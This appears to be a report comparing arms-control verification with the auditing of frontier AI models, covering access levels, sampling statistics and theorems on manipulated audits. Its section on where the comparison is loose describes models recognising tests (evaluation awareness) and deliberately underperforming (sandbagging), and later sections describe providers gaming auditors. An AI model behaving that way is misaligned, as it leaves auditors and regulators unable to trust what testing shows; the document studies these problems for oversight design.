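# Remote Observation and On-Site Inspection of Frontier AI Models: Lessons from Arms Control

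## Checking from a distance and checking from inside

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. Governments have used it for nuclear weapons since the 1950s and began using it for chemical weapons later. Researchers and regulators now want something similar for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and for developers, the companies that train and run them.

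Remote observation is checking without going inside. Inspectors can observe a missile base with satellites and other sensors, and they can check a model by sending it queries and examining its outputs. On-site inspection is checking by people or instruments inside the other party's premises. For AI, going inside means getting access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), to the developer's records and staff, or to the buildings where the computers run. An auditor, a person or organization outside the developer that tests its model or checks its claims, may get any of this access or none.

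Staying outside is less intrusive. Its trouble is that several explanations usually fit whatever the outsider can observe.

### A silo and a chatbot

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, one of the two SALT I arms accords. Article I barred both countries from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July of that year. Early in 1973 American intelligence detected new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. A satellite photograph can show a silo and its lid, but not what the silo is for. If these silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union had broken the agreement within a year of signing it.

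President Nixon raised the matter with Leonid Brezhnev in Washington that June. The Soviets answered that the silos were hardened launch-control posts. American officials had guessed the same but could not confirm it at the time, as they acknowledged in a Defense Department paper that Connor forwarded with President Ford's approval (*SALT Compliance*, 1976). More intelligence in 1974 pointed to launch control, but by then officials had begun to worry that the silos could be converted to launch missiles. If the Soviets built them across their whole missile force, they would have about 150 potential launchers. In January 1976 the Americans still had not found any feature that would rule out conversion. They closed the question in early 1977, after about four years, on the basis that the silos were in use as launch-control facilities, according to a State Department report reprinted in the Senate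 Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). An on-site inspector might have established in an afternoon what the silos were, but probably not whether they could be converted.

The AI case is from January 2026, when nine reporters tested new restrictions on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The social media company X had announced the restrictions after Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a mass scale. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) recounts that the reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the subject had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the middle of the month and 29 of 43 near its end, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when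 told subjects don’t consent*.

The reporters established that Grok still made such images on request, which a single output is enough to show. But the rate had dropped from 82% to 67%, and they could not tell whether the model, the company's policy or chance explained the drop. xAI did not answer questions about what it had changed. If nothing had changed, two batches of this size would differ by that much about one time in ten, so chance is a plausible explanation. The refusals were also hard to interpret. Grok's response described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases, and at other times Grok gave no response, a generic error, or pictures of different people.

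### What verification consists of

Article I specified a date and an object that analysts could count. X wrote its own rule, which covered public posts on X and added restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", without naming those places. A reporter with an image therefore could not always tell whether it broke the rule.

The next step is the declaration, in which the inspected party states what it has and where, so that inspectors can check its account. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that later arms treaties depend on regular exchanges of such data, which the parties then verify selectively. In the silo case, the Americans worked from their own estimate of 1,618 Soviet launchers, built or under construction. X should have made a declaration about Grok, because European Union law requires very large platforms to report on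 the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual reports X had filed assessed Grok.

Observation rarely settles whether a party is complying, so someone has to judge the evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as tools that give one party "greater confidence" in another's compliance, which is a matter of degree. In Washington, a working group from the diplomatic, military and intelligence agencies decided whether a piece of intelligence raised a compliance question, and the president decided whether to take it up with Moscow.

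Finally, the two governments could respond through a standing joint commission, which met in private to argue such questions out and dealt with the silos. There is no equivalent forum for Grok's case. The European Commission announced an investigation of X on 26 January 2026, and its outcome was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

### Ways of looking at a weapon

National technical means are the satellites, seismometers and signals intelligence that a state itself uses to check compliance with a treaty. SALT I relied only on these means for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them.

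On-site inspection came into the missile treaties later, in several forms. A baseline inspection checks the initial declaration soon after a treaty takes effect. In routine inspections, inspectors return to declared sites, often at short notice, to check that the declared numbers are still accurate. Under permanent monitoring, inspectors or instruments stay at the gate of a site such as a missile factory and count what leaves. In a challenge inspection, inspectors go to a suspected site at short notice when another party to the treaty demands it.

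Baseline and routine visits mostly test whether a declaration is correct, while challenge inspections test whether it is complete. Mayhew and colleagues say that no single measure is a "golden key" and that each covers gaps left by the others.

Two other methods limit what inspectors learn. Managed access is a set of negotiated limits on what inspectors see, meant to let them answer their question while protecting unrelated secrets. An information barrier is stricter. It is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

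### Ways of looking at a model

The usual vocabulary for checking AI models comes from software testing. The table follows the scheme set out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | One thing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs, no more | Trying to coax a forbidden answer out of the model |
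| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as output probabilities or selected activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input) | Measuring how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to turn up |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (which show how small changes in the input or the weights would shift the output), and the ability to retrain the model | Retraining the model to see whether a dormant capability surfaces |
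| Outside-the-box information | Records about the model: training data, code, internal test results, deployment details, staff accounts | Finding out whether the test questions were already in the training data |

Grey-box access can let an auditor measure rare behavior that black-box testing would probably miss. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If the interface also reports the probability of each token (a word or fragment of a word), the auditor can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens to calculate directly how often the model would give it.

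Outside-the-box information is independent of the three levels of access to a model. An auditor can have all of a model's weights but know nothing about its training data, or have complete records but no model to test.

Authors also draw the boundaries differently. Casper and colleagues count all retraining as white-box, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class retraining on the auditor's own data as grey-box. When a developer announces that outsiders had "grey-box access", it is therefore useful to ask what they could run. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, about as close as AI auditing comes to managed access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights.

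Black-box access is the lowest level of access, and the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. There is a decent case for it as a minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and works regardless of the system's internals.

### What is there to check?

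"Verifying frontier AI" can mean checking the computing facility, the model, or the company's conduct. An outsider can see much of the facility, some of the model, and very little of the company's conduct.

Facilities are the part of AI development most like missile silos. Computing power is physical, detectable and countable, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes, and a single manufacturer makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. Small or hidden ones are harder to find. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), satellite, aerial and infrared images can help, especially when inspectors can follow up, but a site that is under water or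 otherwise well concealed would be hard to detect this way.

A picture of a data centre shows the building, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The same chips can do either, so this is the silo problem again. Instruments inside the data centre don't automatically solve it. The UN board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that could be added to existing hardware, but says they could not confirm what the hardware was computing. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about human inspectors, and argue that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for ideal technical tools that do not exist yet.

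Outside observers can see a model only through its outputs, and only once it is on sale or the developer lets someone test it. Inspecting it from inside gives better evidence but does not guarantee an answer. The UN board warns that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them; missile inspectors did not have this problem with missiles.

A company's conduct, such as whether it ran the safety tests it describes and acted on the results, leaves almost nothing for outsiders to photograph or query. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Prompting the model would not have revealed this. Sometimes an auditor receives only an assurance, the equivalent of an arms control declaration that no inspection has verified. For example, Charnock and colleagues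 mention that METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

Checking a single commitment can require three kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer promises to run safety tests before starting any training run above a certain size. Satellite images can provide evidence of whether the hardware exists, and queries can provide evidence about the resulting model, but only records or staff can show that the tests came first.

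### Where the comparison is loose

It is tempting to say that queries are the satellites of AI and weights are the factory floor. That works up to a point.

Unlike satellite observation, a black-box test before release needs permission from the developer, who also decides how long the test lasts and which filters stand between the tester and the model. Testing a public product is much closer to national technical means. The Reuters reporters did it without asking permission, and governments do the same with foreign developers' models. In July 2026, American and British government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a Chinese company's model. But testers who don't ask permission get the commercial version, and Charnock and colleagues warn that its guardrails can obscure what the underlying model can do.

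Open-weight models are easier to inspect from inside than missiles, because anyone can download their weights. An outsider can have white-box access without asking the developer, whereas no state has made its missiles available in this way. NIST lists two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, among those its AI centre assessed in 2026.

Querying a model remotely is less direct than photographing a silo by satellite, because whoever runs the internet address being queried chooses what answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints where resellers claimed to offer named models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The researchers sent prompts whose answers tend to differ from model to model and used the answers as a fingerprint. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed to match the model they were sold as. The researchers caution that a fingerprint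 pointing to another model supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it, and that an endpoint that passes today may serve something else next week. They also chose not to contact the resellers during the audit, because a warning might have changed what the endpoints did.

These were resellers, not developers, but a developer has at least as much control over its own endpoint. Detection is getting cheaper. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method that needs 200 queries and less than $0.16 in fees. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, it scores each answer by how typical it would be of the claimed model, so the auditor needs a copy of that model on its own machines, and only the developer has a copy of an unreleased frontier model.

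The superpowers could also obstruct each other's view. In 1977 the Soviets stretched a large net over a test launcher, and for years the Americans put shelters over their own silos during construction work. The covers were visible, so each side noticed and complained, and both eventually removed them. A swapped AI model is harder to notice from a distance because it still returns ordinary-looking text.

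Coverage also differs. A satellite can, in principle, photograph every silo in a missile field and so provide a complete count, but an auditor cannot try every input to a model. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence about the prompts the auditor didn't think of than about those the auditor tried.

Finally, an AI model may itself react to being inspected, whereas a missile does not. A missile's crew might react, and so might an AI developer. Casper and colleagues note that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers on them and leave the underlying flaw in place. The model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Charnock and colleagues report that testers raised this concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of capability,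 which is called sandbagging. Either one would undercut the assurance in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, because that holds only if the model treats the auditor like any other customer.

Judging how far to rely on remote observation or on-site inspection draws on theory, what treaties allowed, and the record of cheating, mistakes and refusals. For AI, the evidence comes from experiments that vary an auditor's access, audits of frontier models, laws and proposals, and designs for inspecting a data centre without exposing its secrets.

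## What theory says about the limits of each

On-site inspection would settle many of the questions that satellites and queries leave open, but inspectors also see things they did not come to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this side effect is the main obstacle to arms control.

### When both sides want a deal and cannot have one

Two rivals could in principle agree to the outcome an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete. A state that means to comply could prove it by opening its bases and factories until nothing could stay hidden, so something must discourage states from doing that.

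In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. Ignoring the discounting of future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an unfinished one. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is the gain from the finished weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. The loss includes both λ and τ because the reward ends whether the programme is revealed by success or by monitoring.

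Suppose, for illustration, that the programme costs almost nothing and has a 10% chance of success per period. Monitoring must then catch an unfinished programme a third of the time if the weapon is worth four times the reward, and 78% of the time if it is worth eight times the reward.

Monitoring has a ceiling as well as this floor, because what inspectors learn helps their own government to fight or out-arm the other side. Past some point, that government would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. The inspected state knows this and will not allow that much inspection. If the floor were 78% and the ceiling 60%, no amount of inspection would satisfy both sides, and they would pay for an arms race although both would prefer a deal.

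Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a workable arms control deal would always exist, however tempting the weapon.

How far an inspection can go depends on what else it would reveal. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the country's weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. Anyone who inspected it thoroughly enough to rule out the weapons would also have learned how to get past Saddam's guards.

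States can limit weapons without inspections when their own intelligence is good enough to verify compliance. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships this way, because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. The same powers never agreed to limit their armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspectors.

These cases fit the theory well, but the theory has a weakness: the severity of the trade-off can be measured only from what officials thought at the time, and officials changed their minds. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its military was resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect anything that mattered in a war, and this reassessment was part of the reason the trade-off became milder.

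Coe and Vaynman wrote about states, but an AI developer faces a similar problem, because the weights an auditor would want to examine are also the product a competitor would want to steal. This is why the arrangement Casper and colleagues describe is appealing: auditors can run any analysis they like but cannot copy the weights. A domestic regulator seldom gains from ruining the company it inspects, so a developer should be able to tolerate more intrusive inspection than rival states would accept from each other.

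### Silos, fermenters and training clusters

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why the trade-off is mild for some technologies and severe for others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on size and appearance, whether the two versions share a development path, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration makes a close look more dangerous because it exposes more information unrelated to the inspection.

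Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 armament technologies into the four resulting groups, some of them more than once because the technology changed.

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a mix of verification measures | Nuclear fuel production: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones: no agreement |

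Missile silos belong in the easiest group, but rockets were not always in it. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles had moved into hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed at well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections.

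Vaynman's paper with Coe attributes this change to better satellites, while the paper with Volpe attributes it to differences between the two kinds of rocket. The latter cites a 1971 American intelligence estimate that told them apart by their physical differences and development paths. Both explanations are probably partly right. For AI, the first implies a need for better sensors, and the second implies a need to design technology so that permitted uses look different from forbidden ones.

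The scheme does not cover cases like the ambiguous silos of 1973. Both possible uses of those silos were military, and Vaynman and Volpe's concept of distinguishability does not measure how easily an observer can tell a permitted military use from a forbidden one.

Unlike a missile silo, a fermenter has many civilian uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that it may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a plant full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system. Daley warns against blaming technology alone, since the talks on such a system also ran into disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

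Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to distinguish. Yet they put chemical technology in a group with better prospects for arms control, and the chemical weapons treaty does have intrusive inspections. The two variables cannot explain that difference by themselves, which is another reason for caution.

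A training cluster, the thousands of linked chips on which a developer trains a frontier model, is a large installation like a missile silo, but it has multiple uses like a fermenter. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, an inspector might need chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. The inspector would then also learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks were.

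Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the bottom right cell, which they call the "dead zone". They suggest governing what states do with AI instead of what they possess, and admit that violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. Their prediction about AI is a forecast, not one of their cases, and it concerns military AI systems more than the clusters behind them.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about clusters. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious work, with purpose-built hardware and cryptographic tools. Even then, they expect only limited progress for AI-enabled weapons. On this view, engineers can add distinguishability to a data centre. The history of rockets gives that some support, although the Soviets did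 not put their missiles in silos to help American analysts.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that these problems feed each other. The example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. The loop runs as follows:

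1. The inspected state fears that monitoring data will give away more than compliance. Even a series of bare totals could show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and a pattern of chip outages could show how reliable the country's computing is. So it restricts the data.
2. With less data, the other state is less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Politicians and officials whose consent the agreement needs point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
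4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more afraid of espionage.

AI makes software better at finding violations in the same data, but also better at extracting secrets. The inspected state also has to worry about what future software will find in data it hands over today. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley gives no example of the whole loop occurring, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a counterexample of sorts. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials dropped their demand for nearly unlimited inspections in favour of narrower ones that exposed less, and reached agreement with the Soviet Union.

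Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Governments can measure an instrument's detection limits and false-alarm rate, but they must still decide how much remaining risk to accept. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, but neither government based its number on seismology.

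Coe and Vaynman regard domestic quarrels of this kind as a symptom, because a government could accept whatever its rival's hawks demanded if inspections gave away no secrets. The argument is logically sound, but it assumes that the hawks will name a standard and stick to it, and Daley expects some of them to present deal-breaking demands as engineering requirements. The floor in Coe and Vaynman's model also includes a political judgement, since someone has to decide how much a violation would be worth to the cheater. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible.

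As a remedy, Daley proposes *filterability*. A monitoring channel is filterable if it separates the answer about compliance from all other information, and if the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on instead of relying on a promise not to look. Designers would have to specify what kind of adversary they are guarding against, test how much information leaks when someone asks repeatedly or combines the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone keeps the results. Daley also wants experts to test suspected evasion methods under assumptions agreed in advance, so that opponents find it harder to present each new hypothetical as a fatal flaw.

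In Coe and Vaynman's terms, filterability could unblock a deal by raising the amount of transparency a state can safely accept without changing the amount needed to verify compliance. It is unclear whether anyone can build it. Daley calls filterability against a state adversary conjecture, and concedes that a filter on one channel cannot stop an intelligence service from combining what comes through with satellite images and hiring data.

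An older approach is to have a neutral body inspect the state and report only whether it is complying. That works only if the inspected state believes the body contains no spies, and Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq.

### What a clean sample is worth

Even with full cooperation, nobody can check everything. Take a data centre with 1,000 racks of chips, and suppose the operator has tampered with 20 of them. Inspectors pick 100 racks at random. The first tampered rack escapes if it is among the 900 they leave alone, which has a probability of 900/1,000. If it does escape, the next one has 899 chances in 999, and so on to the twentieth:

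900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 881/981 ≈ 0.12

So the inspectors have about an 88% chance of opening at least one tampered rack. Opening 138 racks would raise that to 95%. A second random visit to 100 racks would raise it to almost 99%.

This result is encouraging for inspectors, but it depends on several conditions. If the operator needs to alter only two racks, the chance that inspectors open one of them falls to 19%. The calculation also assumes that inspectors always notice tampering when they open an altered rack. If they notice only half the time, their chance of catching the operator in the original example drops to about 64%. Finally, the calculation covers only declared racks. If the operator keeps the altered machines in an undeclared building, the chance is zero, however many of the 1,000 declared racks the inspectors open.

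An auditor who queries a model from outside can take a much larger sample. Suppose 10,000 queries produce no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000, which still allows about 300,000 failures over a billion uses.

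Even this holds only if the test queries resemble what users ask and the model answers both in the same way. Suppose the model, or a filter that the developer has put in front of it, recognises a share r of the test queries and always answers those safely. Only the remaining queries carry any information, and the bound becomes

3 / [(1 − r) × 10,000]

If r is 90%, a billion uses may contain up to 3 million failures. If r is 99%, they may contain up to 30 million, and if r is 100%, there is no bound. The auditor sees the same 10,000 clean answers in every case, so they cannot work out r from those answers.

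### Auditing someone who knows the auditor

Researchers who study audits of online platforms have proved theorems about this worry. Most of the theorems are about testing whether simple yes-or-no classifiers, such as systems that approve loans, treat two groups of people equally. They apply to frontier models only by analogy.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a user cannot tell from a single explanation whether a remote service has given the real reason for a decision, because the operator can always invent an innocent rule that fits the one decision the user has seen. They compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away for their skin colour but blames their shoes, which the guest cannot disprove alone.

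Comparing two decisions can expose a false explanation that a single decision cannot. If a bouncer says he turned a guest away because of his shoes, but he admits another guest in the same shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Such a contradictory pair exists whenever a service relies on the forbidden feature, so a user who tried every possible input would find one, but nobody can try every input to a modern model. Finding a pair proves that the service lied, but failing to find one does not prove that it was honest.

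*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that answers an auditor's questions and then switches to another model. The new model gives the same answers to those questions but answers others however the platform likes. If the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the auditor can do no better than choosing questions at random, because the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answers to the rest. The paper argues that regulators need more than black-box access.

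The most pessimistic result comes from *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023), which considers a platform that gives auditors a special interface and users the real system. If the auditor sees only the special interface, and the platform knows the questions and the passing mark, the auditor cannot detect any manipulation that meets the mark, no matter how many queries it sends.

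A second source that the platform does not control helps. In an experiment on a standard dataset, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues could detect the manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, although they had to guess people's gender from their names. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) makes the related argument that an auditor can use what it already knows about the task to spot manipulated answers.

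An auditor can check the official interface without an inspection by posing as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers they get with those from the official interface. But an unreleased model has no ordinary customers, so before release the second source has to come from inside the company.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider also depends on how many answers it has to alter. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that altering two answers out of 400 can be enough to hide an excess gap of one percentage point between two groups. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the 400, the chance that those 20 include an altered one is only about 10%. If the provider had to alter a tenth of its answers, the chance would be 88%, the same as for the racks.

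Their protocol uses cryptography to hide which answers count, so the provider has to falsify many more of them. It still needs known questions that the provider cannot pick out, because if the provider recognises them all, the chance of detection is zero again.

These results assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a platform that acts through a colluding auditor.

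Auditors with inside access can still miss things. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what they could catch at different levels of disclosure. If a developer edits a model's parameters by hand, auditors cannot detect the edit by querying the model, but they can with the training data and code. If the developer instead trains many models and submits the one that looks best, retraining from the same data and code will not reveal this selection, because the submitted model was never edited. Auditors would need records of the whole search. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some hidden behaviour can in principle escape white-box inspection.

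### How often do people cheat?

These theories don't estimate how likely a particular government or developer is to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the parties never cheat on a workable deal, and they make no deal when the temptation to cheat is too strong. The most pessimistic audit theorems, by contrast, assume an opponent who knows every question and will do anything to pass.

Real cheating can be much cruder than the theorems allow for. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This is one case of a company giving an auditor's queries special treatment, and it does not show how common the practice is.

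How much a clean inspection shows depends on how likely tampering seemed beforehand. Suppose the operator has tampered with either 20 of the 1,000 racks or none, and inspectors open 100 and find nothing wrong. If they first put the probability of tampering at 30%, they should now put it at about 5%. If they began at 1%, they should now put it at about 0.1%. The sampling calculation is the same in both cases, so the starting figure has to come from somewhere else, mostly from the record of what inspected parties have done.

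## What inspectors were allowed to see under arms control treaties

Most arms control agreements give inspectors no role. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of 128 agreements, the oldest from 1817. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 40% of these agreements have no oversight, not even a procedure for raising a concern. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, count only 33 treaties with any mechanism for verifying compliance.

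Those 33 deserve a close reading because rivals negotiated the wording. If Coe and Vaynman are right that states fear what inspectors will learn, a clause that lets foreign inspectors live beside a missile factory is good evidence that the host could tolerate their presence. The clause is poor evidence of how often inspectors used that right or what they learned.

### Treaties that kept inspectors out

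In 1972 neither superpower would admit the other's inspectors, so the negotiators limited things that a satellite could check. The State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions intensive research into verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, reflects the results. It allowed no more than 100 interceptor launchers in a deployment area with a radius of 150 kilometres, and it required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. Analysts can count launchers in a satellite photograph and see where a radar is and which way it points.

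In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, as in the Interim Agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment. In effect, each government accepted that the other would photograph it from orbit. But the promise about concealment did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", which left room to argue about covers like the ones the Americans put over their silos.

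The *Treaty on Open Skies* (2002), which NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1992, lets a member fly an unarmed aircraft over another member and photograph any point on its territory, but strictly limits the sensors. The cameras can have a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, meaning that two objects closer together than that blur into one. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. The aircraft may not carry equipment for recording electronic signals, which could be used for eavesdropping, except what the agreed sensors need.

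The host controls a good deal of the procedure:

- It gets at least 72 hours' notice before the visitors arrive and, unless the two sides agree otherwise, at least 24 hours between receiving the route and take-off.
- It can insist on supplying the aircraft itself. If it doesn't, its own monitors ride along.
- Covers stay over the sensors on the way in and out, and nobody can remove them from inside the aircraft.
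- The aircraft may not circle a single point.

The host can't put part of its territory off limits. It may propose a different route because of bad weather, a closed airfield or a flight plan that breaks the rules, but the new route must still permit observation of any point. In practice, access seems to have been more restricted. The Moscow Times (2020) reported an American complaint that Russia was preventing flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily militarised territory on the Baltic.

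Any member of the Open Skies Treaty could request copies of the images from any flight. The images weren't especially good, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, points out that commercial satellites offer a resolution of 25 centimetres. But sharing them let a country with no satellites study the same photograph as Washington or Moscow, without having to take an intelligence agency's word for it. Countries could face a similar problem in trusting each other's evidence about AI data centres, since the governments with the best intelligence may not want to show others how they got it.

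### Sensors first, inspectors second

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It relies mainly on a monitoring network of 337 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. An international centre receives their data and passes them on to the treaty's signatories.

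If the sensors pick up an event that analysts cannot explain, a member state may request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must vote for it. Inspectors may search no more than 1,000 square kilometres, so the sensors have to locate the event fairly well for a visit to be useful.

Under this system, the network remotely detects a suspicious event, and inspectors then go to the site to determine what it was. The stations are already running, but the treaty has not entered into force, and Mayhew and colleagues note that on-site inspections cannot take place until it does.

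### Nuclear sites before and after 1997

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear plants for longer than any other body covered here. Under an agreement the agency drafted in the early 1970s, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the declaration by visiting facilities and taking samples, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

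Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues' (2010) *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history of these rules, explains that for two decades the agreement essentially limited inspectors to certain points inside declared facilities and gave the agency little information about nuclear work elsewhere in the country. The agency could request a special inspection of another location, but it needed the state's consent to get in.

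After Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, governments spent six years negotiating wider inspection rights. States that accept the resulting Additional Protocol of 1997 must report more broadly on their nuclear industry and let inspectors into every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also seek access elsewhere when the state's information is inconsistent. They can take environmental samples away from declared facilities, wiping surfaces or collecting soil and water to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site.

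*Review of the Negotiation* also notes that the agency once proposed reports and checks on both imports and exports of nuclear equipment. The final text requires reports on exports only, with no systematic verification, and the equipment lists leave out goods that also have non-nuclear uses. A similar omission would defeat an AI agreement, because almost every advanced AI chip is a dual-use good. The nuclear powers also got lighter treatment. The United States accepted all the protocol's measures, while China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their dealings with states that had no nuclear weapons.

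South Africa went further than any of these texts required. After dismantling its nuclear weapons, it gave the IAEA "any time, anywhere" access so that the agency could reconstruct the programme and check that nothing remained. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this. A state that has given up its weapons has fewer military secrets to lose by admitting inspectors, and more to gain from others believing that it has disarmed.

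### Living next to the factory

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification, according to the negotiating history published with the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987). The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years.

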